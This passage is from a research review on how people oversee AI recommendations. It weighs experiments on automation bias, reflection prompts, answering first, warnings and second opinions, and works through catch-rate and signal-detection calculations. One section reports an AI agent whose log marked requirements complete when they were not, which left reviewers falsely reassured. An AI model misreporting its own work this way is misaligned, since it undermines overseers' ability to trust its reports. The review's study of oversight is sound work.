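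Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job. They had to pick candidates on mathematical ability alone. He could verify that ability because the résumés described real people who had taken an international skills test. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some had no AI, and the others had one that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or 100 percent of the time. Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their AI was and gave them 12 practice cases with feedback, so the results come from the other 32. He left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below combine the averages for recruiters without AI with his estimates of each AI's effect.

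| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendations followed** | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| **Right decisions** | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| **Seconds per résumé** | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs became less attentive and did worse as a result. The evidence for this is thin. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a score that also reflected how confident they were in each decision, and that result was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

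The times don't show that recruiters stopped paying attention either. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no AI, while the weaker AI slowed people down by ten seconds. The groups didn't differ reliably in how often they clicked to open parts of a résumé, so the extra time probably went on thinking about much the same facts and produced few if any additional right decisions.

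A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85 percent AI would have made the right decision 85 percent of the time, but the recruiters who used it did so only 74 percent of the time. They overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations when only about 15 were wrong, so at least 11 of the recommendations they overrode were correct. Recruiters with the perfect AI rejected 15 percent of its recommendations, although Dell'Acqua had told them that it was right more than 99 percent of the time.

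The experiment differs from the model because, in the model, checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua assumed this for simplicity and argues that the tension between accuracy and effort would remain without it. That may be so, but recruiters working alone were right only 72 percent of the time. When people with that accuracy check an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, more effort may well lead to more wrongful overrides.

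These experiments also made errors far more common than an agency would tolerate. Every mark that Goulas and colleagues showed was wrong, as were most of the values in Beck's scored tables, and 15 percent of the recommendations from Dell'Acqua's better imperfect AI. Suppose instead that errors are rare, that a check takes one minute, and that it finds 80 percent of the wrong recommendations. The number of checks for each correction is 1/(error rate × 0.8):

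| Wrong recommendations | Checks per correction | Time per correction |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10** | 12.5 | 12.5 minutes |
| **1 in 100** | 125 | about 2 hours |
| **1 in 1,000** | 1,250 | about 21 hours |

If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 400 cases a day will have no errors to find on about two days out of three. Her days would look much the same if she stopped checking, because she would seldom hear about the errors she missed.

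Spending twenty-one hours to catch one error is wasteful if the error is a mistyped invoice, but well worth it if a child is in danger. The reviewer spends those hours while somebody else suffers the error, so checking can feel wasteful to her even when it is worthwhile for the agency. Paying her for accuracy would hardly change this, since she could accept every recommendation and still be right 99.9 percent of the time. Skitka's flight simulation comes closest to these conditions because its aid was mostly reliable, but she didn't compare different error rates, so it can't show that students followed wrong directives because errors were rare.

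### What more thought could fix

Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of wrong value, and their results are the best evidence on whether missed errors are lapses. Workers caught 82 percent of values with a spelling mistake, such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of values from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions. They caught only 31 percent of values that broke the definitions they were supposed to apply. The same people made all of these judgements in one sitting, so general carelessness can't explain the difference.

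Anyone who compares the AI's value closely with the table should spot a confused digit, so a second look would probably catch many of the 18 percent of these errors that workers missed. It would help less with errors of definition, because workers had the rules at the bottom of every screen but didn't understand how to apply them. In one table, the AI's value was right, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21 percent of workers judged it correctly, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. If workers misunderstand a rule, thinking longer could make them more confident in wrongly overriding the AI.

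The time workers took doesn't suggest many lapses either. They spent an average of 55 seconds both on the screens they judged correctly and on those they got wrong, whereas careless answers would probably be quicker. Workers who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct values. They may have been more conscientious or more anxious, so this doesn't show that slowing the others down would have the same effect.

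Reviewers who lack the decisive fact, such as a student's unrecorded talent in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, cannot find it by being more careful. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists performed better when given information the AI lacked, but did not improve on average when given the AI's predictions.

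| Cause of a missed error | Example | Could more thought remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlooking a visible slip** | Confused digits in an emissions figure | Probably |
| **Deferring to the source** | Harsh marks under an AI label | Possibly, if the reviewer works out her own answer |
| **Giving all advice the same weight** | Forecasters who ignore when they know more | Possibly, if she asks what the algorithm doesn't know |
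| **Objecting costs effort** | Having to type in the right value | No, but making it easier to object could |
| **Checking seldom pays** | Errors in one case out of 1,000 | Only if someone makes her check, and she still bears the cost |
| **Not understanding the rule** | Emissions that don't meet the definition | No, she needs training |
| **Missing facts** | A student's unrecorded talent | No, she needs the facts |

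In several of the studies, it is impossible to tell which of these causes applied. A teacher could have left the 5 unchanged because she never counted the ticks, or because she counted four and assumed there was a good reason for the 5. A prompt to count would help only in the first case. Goulas and colleagues did not ask whether teachers had noticed that the mark was wrong. In Dong and colleagues' study, video raters often noticed a bad score without changing their own.

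Dell'Acqua measured effort, but he varied it only indirectly, through the quality of the AI. When a recruiter with the 85 percent AI accepted a wrong recommendation, she may have looked too briefly, or the résumé may not have shown how good the candidate was at maths. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give some reviewers a second look at the same file and others new facts about the case. They would also have to ask all the reviewers whether they thought the recommendation was wrong before they decided what to do.

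## The case that prompting people to think again raises correction

A teacher may leave a software-proposed grade of 5 on work that deserves an 8 because she never counted the ticks. Advocates of reflection prompts believe that many errors are missed this way, by reviewers who have the evidence and know how to read it but have got used to accepting whatever the software proposes. If they are right, making reviewers stop and examine the case will lead them to correct errors they were already able to catch.

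*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) explains the habit as a way to save effort: people act on a general opinion of the software instead of judging each recommendation on its merits. This works well when the software is usually right and fails only on the exceptions, which look like all the other cases until somebody checks. The same habit would explain why adding explanations to recommendations often doesn't help. Some evidence suggests that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent, without asking whether the explanation makes sense for the case.

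Psychologists often describe a prompt as a way to switch a person from fast, automatic thinking to slow, deliberate thinking. Buçinca and colleagues don't regard fast thinking as a defect, since much of an expert's skill is recognising patterns quickly. The prompt only has to interrupt fast thinking where it goes wrong.

### Doctors and their first impressions

The idea comes from medicine, where the wrong recommendation is often the doctor's own first impression. Research suggests that many diagnostic errors come from bias and from putting the facts together badly, and fewer from a lack of knowledge. Medical schools have responded with courses on common mistakes, hoping that doctors will later avoid them. Cognitive forcing is instead applied at the moment of decision, through a checklist, a required pause or a rule that the doctor must first rule out an alternative. According to studies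 that Buçinca and colleagues cite, cognitive forcing improves diagnosis more than the courses do.

Deliberate reflection, a procedure that Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed for doctors, sets out what to do during the pause. The doctor writes down her first diagnosis and lists the findings that support it, then those that count against it. She names alternative diagnoses and goes through the evidence for each in the same way before she decides.

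Suppose a man has chest pain two days after a long flight. He lifted a heavy suitcase, so the doctor suspects a strained muscle. His chest is sore when she presses it, which supports that diagnosis. But he is also short of breath and his pulse is fast, and a strained muscle explains neither. A blood clot in the lung would explain both, and the flight makes one more likely. All these facts were in the notes when she first read them, but with the list she has to account for the ones she passed over.

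In a 2008 experiment by Mamede, Schmidt and a colleague, reflection improved hospital residents' diagnoses of complex and unusual cases but made no difference on routine ones. One would expect this if first impressions of routine cases are mostly right. However, the result doesn't carry over directly to decision support. The residents were questioning their own diagnoses, while a hotline worker has to question a score from someone else's software, which may well have a better record than she does. A case that looks routine to her may also be one that the software has scored wrongly with high confidence.

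### Three ways to interrupt a reviewer

Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI recommendations, and the later experiments on the method build on theirs. They recruited online workers in the United States and analysed the answers of 199. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

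A simulated AI proposed an ingredient to remove and four possible replacements, with the flavour similarity and carbohydrate saving for each. It identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the questions. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and proposed removing one that was already low in carbohydrates. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a second look ought to catch this kind of error by showing that, say, the rice in the photograph was missing from the list.

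Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation straight away, sometimes with a note of how confident it was. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- **Own answer first.** Participants answered without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Recommendation on request.** The suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button.
- **Imposed wait.** They saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion followed after 30 seconds.

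Each participant answered 12 scored questions under each of two conditions, and the AI was wrong on three questions in each set. The table shows how often people correctly chose which ingredient to remove, which was the first step.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong choice** | n/a | 64% | 48% |
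| **Right ingredient, all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right ingredient when the AI was right (calculated)** | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The catch rate more than tripled, from 8 to 27 percent. This experiment is the strongest evidence for reflection prompts, and it supports the theory behind them as well as the remedy. People working alone found the right ingredient on almost half of these questions, so many who followed the AI's wrong choice must have been able to do better. Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost by following the AI.

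Forcing didn't raise accuracy over all the questions, though. The last row suggests that this is because, in 100 questions, forcing would add about four wrongful overrides along with about five corrections. That row is not in the paper, but it can be calculated from the others because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. With an explanation alone, for example, the figure is (56 − 0.25 × 8)/0.75, or 72 percent.

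The same figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. If any departure from the AI's choice counts as an override, people with an explanation overrode 36 percent of the wrong choices and 28 percent of the right ones, for a d′ of about 0.2. With forcing, they overrode 52 and 33 percent, for a d′ of about 0.5, and their criterion fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. They seem to have become more willing to override the AI and also slightly better at telling when it was wrong. But both d′ values are low and the estimate relies on rounded averages, so the evidence for a gain in sensitivity is only suggestive.

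The three designs didn't differ reliably from one another, so it is hard to say what caused the effect. Participants who had to wait might have used the 30 seconds to form their own view. Those who had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion could avoid being misled by never clicking it, without thinking any harder about the suggestion.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones, but no more difficult. Across the conditions, they performed best when the AI was wrong with the designs they trusted and liked least. Staff who choose their own software might therefore pick the version with which they catch the fewest errors.

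### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They measured it with four questions and divided the participants at the median score. They conclude that forcing mostly helped the high scorers, who were already better at the task, and warn that it could widen the gap between the two groups.

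| When the AI was wrong | High scorers, explanation | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanation | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient** | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| **Right ingredient and best replacement** | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong ingredient** | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

The conclusion that people who enjoy thinking benefit more depends on the second row, where the improvement was statistically significant for high scorers but not for low scorers. In the first row, which measures whether people noticed the AI's mistake, both groups improved by a similar amount. Significance in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests.

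In the third row, where the AI came with a plain explanation, high scorers followed its wrong choices more often than low scorers did. Low scorers made more mistakes of their own, so fewer of their answers matched the AI's. High scorers were the best at the task and the most inclined to think about it, yet they were no better protected from the AI's errors. This is hard to explain if people miss errors because they lack ability. It fits the idea that even careful people put in less effort once they have a recommendation.

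### What a prompt should ask

None of these designs told people what to think about while they paused. The doctor's list does, by asking for the findings that don't fit. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that ask a definite question, in an experiment on AI-assisted writing. (They describe the meal experiment as having required people to consider why the AI might be wrong, but it only made them wait, ask or answer first.)

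The 214 participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States, reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, the AI presented a plan, usually of six steps, and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps. These errors carried over into the drafts. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a prompt, rated the work again and then wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

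For the assumptions prompt, participants selected a step in the plan and decided what the AI must have assumed to propose it, either choosing from a list or writing their own answer. For the what-if prompt, another group identified the most critical step and described how the result would change if that step failed or was done differently. A third group answered both prompts, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

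People given the assumptions prompt overlooked the planted errors least often, and people given the what-if prompt overlooked them most often. The difference between those two groups was reliable (p = 0.008), but neither group differed reliably from the control group. The experiment therefore gives a reason to prefer the assumptions prompt to the what-if prompt, but it doesn't show that either is better than no prompt. The paper plots the rates without giving exact figures, so its catch rates can't be compared precisely with the 27 percent in the meal experiment.

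On sound drafts, the control group raised the most needless objections and the assumptions group the fewest, although these differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the assumptions prompt made people more discerning, since a prompt that only made them more willing to object would have increased needless objections.

An appendix to the paper ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the main text. Its statistical model, which adjusts for the task and for participants' characteristics, puts accuracy at 33 percent with the assumptions prompt, 42 percent with both prompts, 52 percent with no prompt and 58 percent with the what-if prompt. The model also reverses which tasks people found harder, so the most likely explanation is that mistakes were coded as correct answers. Even if that is right, one test in the appendix finds a reliable difference between the assumptions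 prompt and no prompt (p = 0.002) and another does not (p = 0.33). Until somebody resolves these discrepancies, the case for the assumptions prompt rests on the simpler comparison with the what-if prompt.

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people while they worked, and found that both questions led them back to steps in the plan they had skipped and source documents they had barely read. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. When the assumptions prompt made them look at a particular step, they realised that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source. Balakrishnan and colleagues tried a similar remedy with forecasters, who made smaller errors once they knew which facts the algorithm used, and so where its information ended.

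People's impressions were again a poor measure of how well the prompts worked. Participants who answered both prompts found them more helpful than those who answered only one, but they didn't reliably overlook fewer errors than anyone else. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that a second question divides people's attention. Answering the assumptions prompt alone also seemed less demanding than answering both, so an agency that adopts prompts has some reason to ask only one good question.

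### Answering before the machine does

The simplest way for an agency to make reviewers think for themselves is to have them record their own answer before the recommendation appears. Usually the software shows its assessment first, and an official confirms or changes it without having stated a view. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. They may be anchoring on its rating, which means treating it as a starting point and adjusting too little.

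Agudo, Liberal and colleagues imitated that procedure with 150 lay people in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Participants read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the last. Participants could rate the probability as high, medium or low.

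One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a judgement on a separate screen. The other group gave their judgement first, and afterwards saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. These are the shares who gave the right answer in the case where the AI was wrong:

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| **Own judgement, without the AI's rating on the screen** | 66% | 37% |
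| **Decision to confirm or change the AI's rating** | 43% | 34% |

In the top row, the people who judged first scored 66 percent before they had seen the AI's rating, so the gap between 66 and 37 percent measures how much wrong advice lowers scores. Judging first protects people from wrong advice only if it improves their decisions after they see that advice, and the difference there was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.26).

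In the group that judged first, 49 of 74 people gave the right answer by themselves, but only 32 were right after they saw the AI's wrong rating. Of the 42 who were then wrong, just ten accepted the AI's rating, and the other 32 chose "medium". A wrong recommendation can evidently lead reviewers away from the right answer even when they don't accept it.

In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI's rating was wrong in three of them. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating put guilt at 18 on average, and people who saw the rating first put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But 31 percent of the people who judged first corrected all three wrong ratings, compared with 30 percent of the others.

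Correct recommendations helped people, and having people judge first delays that help. In the first experiment, 63 percent of the people who had seen the AI's rating were right about both of the cases the AI got right, compared with 35 percent of those who hadn't seen it yet. The second experiment showed no reliable difference of this kind. Agudo and colleagues don't report how often either group changed a correct rating, so the rate of wrongful overrides is unknown.

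They sensibly conclude that the person's first answer should be kept, instead of relying on the person to defend it. The person would judge the case, the AI would give a second opinion, and somebody else would settle any disagreement. In their first experiment, at least the 49 people who were right initially would have disagreed with the AI's wrong rating, so the case would have gone to another person at least two thirds of the time. Only 43 percent of participants corrected the rating themselves. Whoever settles the disagreement would have to look at the evidence before learning which answer came from the AI, or the AI's answer could anchor them too.

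Experts respond differently. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Some saw an AI's estimates together with the X-ray. The others recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the estimates and could then revise it.

The radiologists who answered first agreed less often with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed a provisional diagnosis that the AI contradicted, and they found its advice less useful. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is worrying. Answering first took them no longer. The order had little effect on findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal.

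A greater readiness to object would make people agree less with both right and wrong advice. Whether that helps depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Here the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so relying on it less should have made their answers worse. Yet radiologists who saw its estimates immediately did only marginally better than those who answered first, because they adopted some of its mistakes along with its correct findings. Both sides of the argument can cite this result, since answering first led radiologists to follow fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones.

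Judging before seeing the machine's answer failed in opposite ways in the two studies. Agudo's lay participants gave up good answers once they saw the machine's, while the radiologists kept their answers whether or not they were good. Professional confidence is the obvious explanation, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. The radiologist study was small, and the researchers chose its X-rays partly because experts disagreed about them. They then treated the majority opinion of 10 to 13 earlier experts as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" by the radiologists and the machine may be matters of opinion.

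### Warning people that the machine makes mistakes

A warning is the easiest prompt to add, since it needs only a sentence at the start. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments on an invented disease. Participants diagnosed the disease from pictures of tissue samples, based on whether there were more dark or light cells. They classified 60 samples with suggestions from a biased AI, whose mistakes all went in the same direction, and then 25 alone.

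In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group learned that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and another that it was right 80 percent of the time. Although the two statements are equivalent, students who heard about the errors followed fewer of the wrong suggestions and carried less of the AI's bias into the samples they classified alone. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and show bias, without any percentage, also reduced the bias that people adopted from the AI.

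A catch rate doesn't measure that second benefit. A reviewer who picks up the machine's bias will find its next biased recommendation reasonable, and she will make the same mistake herself when the system is down. If a warning keeps her from adopting the bias, it protects her ability to correct later errors as well as the current one.

The third experiment added a group that received the warning but no AI. People who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than this group, so the warning reduced the harm from the AI but did not remove it. This was a hard test, because people could do the task well by themselves and an AI that was wrong a fifth of the time could help them little. Where the AI is better than the people reviewing its recommendations, people with both the warning and the AI could easily outperform those working without it.

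A general warning doesn't show people which recommendations to doubt. Vicente and Matute describe research by Kim and Song in which people who were told how accurate an AI was accepted fewer of its recommendations than people who weren't, however the researchers phrased this information. Other work suggests that telling users about a system's errors may lead them to check more, but hasn't clearly shown that their decisions improve. A mark beside a doubtful passage or figure would at least show a reviewer where to look. But the software would have to identify which parts of its output are doubtful, and high-confidence errors would go unmarked.

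### Interrupting only some decisions

Buçinca and colleagues expect people to resist software that interrupts them constantly, and propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Their own results show how much this could matter. Forcing raised the share of right answers by 19 points when the AI was wrong, and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. Suppose that it had the same effects in the invented caseload of 1,000, where 200 cases are borderline and 800 are typical:

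| | Borderline | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations** | 60 | 40 |
| **Right recommendations** | 140 | 760 |
| **Extra corrections with forcing** | 11 | 8 |
| **Extra wrongful overrides with forcing** | 7 | 38 |
| **Change in total errors** | 4 fewer | 30 more |

Forcing people to think again on every case would add 26 errors, while forcing them to do so only on the borderline cases would remove four. A 30-second wait adds up to more than eight hours over all 1,000 cases, but less than two hours over the 200 borderline ones. On these figures, forcing reduces errors only where more than about one recommendation in five is wrong. That is true near the cut-off in this caseload, but an error rate that high would be alarming anywhere else.

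The weak point in the calculation is the 5-point loss on right recommendations, which comes from rounded averages. The true loss could easily be zero or 10 points. If it is zero, forcing reduces errors on both kinds of case and takes only time and patience. The calculation also assumes that forcing works equally well near the cut-off and far from it, which nobody has tested. Habit may be strongest on typical cases, where the recommendation looks safest. If so, an interruption could help more there than the table shows.

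In typical cases, forcing people to think again would produce about five wrongful overrides for each extra correction. A child-protection hotline might accept that ratio, but a firm that checks invoices would not.

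## The case that second thoughts do little, and what prompts change

Thinking longer won't supply a fact missing from the file or teach a reviewer a rule she has misunderstood. Sceptics add that second thoughts can introduce errors. The reviewer in the invented caseload accepts 915 of the 1,000 recommendations, and only 60 of those are wrong. Suppose a prompt makes her reverse one acceptance in ten, chosen more or less at random. She would correct six errors and reverse about 86 right decisions. To correct as many errors as she introduced, she would have to be 14 times as likely to reverse a wrong acceptance as a right one, and a pause alone is unlikely to make her that selective.

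### Doctors who thought twice

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) tested a version of deliberate reflection on 186 medical students in Ireland. The students read four written cases, including one of appendicitis. One group gave the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other students also had to list either two or six alternatives, with the evidence for and against each, before giving a final diagnosis.

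| | First impression right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis somewhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First impression only** | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| **Two alternatives** | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| **Six alternatives** | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The final diagnoses were no more accurate with reflection than without it. Students corrected 30 wrong first impressions and abandoned 40 right ones, or roughly 13 percent of the wrong ones and 19 percent of the right ones. The difference between 30 and 40 could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that reflection did harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit either.

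Students who reflected wrote down the right diagnosis about 70 percent of the time but often failed to choose it. They listed it that often partly because anyone who names three diseases is more likely to include the right one. A longer list could still help a doctor who can order a test for each disease on it. It would help a hotline worker less, because the worker has to either open an investigation or close the call.

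Lambe and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. Students may reason slowly and analytically even when asked for a first impression, which would leave reflection little to add. The cases were also difficult but not complex, and earlier studies had found that reflection helped mainly with complex ones. The researchers' earlier review had found guided reflection the most consistently successful method of its kind across five studies, and one null result with novices doesn't overturn that. None of these students had advice from a machine, so the experiment shows how people treat their own first answers, which they may defend more stubbornly than a computer's.

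Simply telling doctors to slow down has worked less well. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested second-year residents from three Canadian medical schools. They told some to be "careful, thorough, and reflective" and others to answer as quickly as possible. The first group took 30 percent longer on each case but was no more accurate.

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two more trials with the same outcome. In one, emergency physicians and residents were no more accurate when they had more time and no interruptions. In the other, a slow-down strategy didn't help trainees or senior doctors on cases designed to induce bias. ICE Blog's *Diagnostic Reasoning* mentions a study in which interrupting doctors with unrelated medical trivia and overhead pages while they worked on a case did not affect their accuracy.

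These results are easier to explain if errors come mainly from gaps in knowledge rather than from haste, because a doctor who has never heard of a disease can't diagnose it by thinking longer. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, treat knowledge as central to diagnostic skill.

Advocates can fairly object that "be careful" is a poor prompt, since it doesn't tell anyone what to look for. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors: Taking a Second Look is Not Enough*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) note that reflection under an experimenter's control has helped people correct errors in some situations. They examine what happens when doctors decide for themselves whether to reflect.

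### Radiologists, and people who check an AI agent

The doctors in those trials had no advice from software. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested 92 radiologists who could get such advice. Each examined 15 mammograms and rated both breasts on a standard five-step scale of suspicion, for a total of 2,760 ratings. For each breast, they could click a button to see a rating they believed came from a real AI, but the researchers had written these 30 ratings themselves and made 8 of them wrong.

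In one part of the study, three groups of radiologists first watched a video about AI's strengths in medicine, its failings or both, and a fourth group saw no video. The researchers call this attitudinal priming. The video about failings, in effect a long warning, made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. In the other part, the researchers tested a heatmap of suspicious areas and a chart of the factors behind each suggestion, and these also made no significant difference.

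Across all the groups, radiologists gave the right rating 78 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, and a wrong rating 72 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Their errors also tended to match the AI's in size and direction. When they disagreed with the AI, they were right only 30 percent of the time, so a prompt that only produced more disagreement would probably have made their ratings less accurate.

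The study is better evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists than that warnings fail. Its 92 participants were split into seven groups of about 13, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. No group worked without the AI, so some of the 72 percent may have been difficult cases that radiologists would have misjudged anyway. Still, Vicente and Matute found that one sentence of warning changed how lay people used an AI's suggestions, while a whole video had no measurable effect on these professionals.

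People who review an AI agent's work have a longer record to check. An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps by itself, such as searching several websites for a price. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common error, made six times, was to estimate the youth price after failing to find it. Only three people noticed this error, and none of them arrived at the right figure.

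In the second experiment, people judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they had a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the gap only weakly suggests that the list helped more. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach looked reasonable. It usually was, but the agent had carried out some small step incorrectly.

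The researchers then built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the evidence for each, and compared it with an ordinary log of the agent's actions. Each participant judged four answers with the interface and four with the log, and two in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Right judgements** | 73% | 77% |
| **Time to recognise a wrong answer** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
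| **Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7)** | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point gain is only two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary log or the new interface, and that the gain came from two right answers they no longer rejected. They found errors faster with the new interface, but the estimate is uncertain enough to include no gain in speed. The rise in confidence is worrying because a reviewer who feels surer of a wrong answer has less reason to ask a colleague.

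Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside requirements contributed. The interface showed a check mark whenever the agent's log listed a requirement as complete, even if it wasn't. A prompt that relies on a system's account of its own work can therefore reassure people about the step that failed.

### Sharper judgement or more objections

A prompt can raise the catch rate by helping reviewers tell the algorithm's errors from its correct outputs, or just by making them more willing to object. An experiment that reports only the catch rate therefore can't settle the dispute between advocates and sceptics.

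Suppose that a prompt raises the catch rate in the invented caseload from 40 to 55 percent, and wrongful overrides from 5 to 7 percent. The first number looks like a triumph and the second like a rounding error. Her d′ also rises:

d′ = z(0.55) − z(0.07) = 0.13 + 1.48 ≈ 1.60

It was 1.39 before, so she has become better at recognising errors. But while she corrects 15 more of the 100 errors (15 percent), she also wrongly overrides 18 more of the 900 correct recommendations (2 percent), so the final decisions contain 108 errors instead of 105.

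The prompt also lowered her criterion, from about 0.95 to 0.68. If her d′ had risen to 1.60 while her criterion stayed the same, the total would have fallen to about 92. Her greater readiness to object added 16 errors, which more than cancelled the gain. Even before the prompt, she was too ready to object for a caseload with so few errors.

Now suppose that she reaches the same 55 percent catch rate with no gain in sensitivity. Keeping d′ at 1.39 requires a wrongful-override rate of about 10 percent:

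z(wrongful-override rate) = 0.13 − 1.39 = −1.26

| | Catch rate | Wrongful-override rate | d′ | Corrections | Wrongful overrides | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No prompt** | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| **Prompt that sharpens judgement** | 55% | 7% | 1.60 | 55 | 63 | 108 |
| **Prompt that only increases objections** | 55% | 10% | 1.39 | 55 | 92 | 137 |

One of the last two prompts leaves 29 more errors than the other, although they look equally good if only the catch rates are reported.

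Whether a prompt helps also depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the reviewer without a prompt would leave 120 errors and add 40, for a total of 160. With the first prompt she would leave 90 and add 56, for a total of 146. The same prompt, with the same effect on her, now removes 14 errors overall. It adds as many errors as it removes when about 12 percent of recommendations are wrong. Experiments usually make errors much more common than that so that there are enough to study, which makes any prompt look better than it would in an office with a good algorithm.

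Telling the two kinds of prompt apart takes a lot of data. If one reviewer handled 1,000 cases with the first prompt and 1,000 without it, the standard error of the difference in d′ would be about 0.2, as large as the difference itself. An agency would need roughly 7,000 cases in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference, even if all its reviewers were alike.

### Second opinions

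A second opinion should help more than a pause because it gives the reviewer something new to consider. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* by asking online workers in the United States to decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The workers saw an AI's answer for every review, and 15 of its answers were right. Some workers also saw the answer of another person who had judged the same reviews without the AI.

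In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion appeared on every review. When it came from people who usually agreed with the AI, workers accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but rejected about 6 points more of its right ones. In 100 decisions, that would mean three extra corrections and four to five extra wrongful overrides. Accuracy didn't change significantly. On these figures, the second opinion reduces errors only if more than a third of the AI's answers are wrong.

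Lu and colleagues also found that, on individual reviews, a second opinion that agreed with the AI didn't make people any more likely to follow it. Where second opinions usually agreed with the AI, one that disagreed cut the odds of people following the AI by about 70 percent, and by nearly the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. People seem to have treated disagreement as a general reason for doubt, without working out whether the AI or the second opinion was mistaken. Sceptics say much the same about prompts in general.

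A second experiment, with 516 workers, produced much the same pattern whether they thought the second opinion came from a person or from another AI. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups with second opinions.

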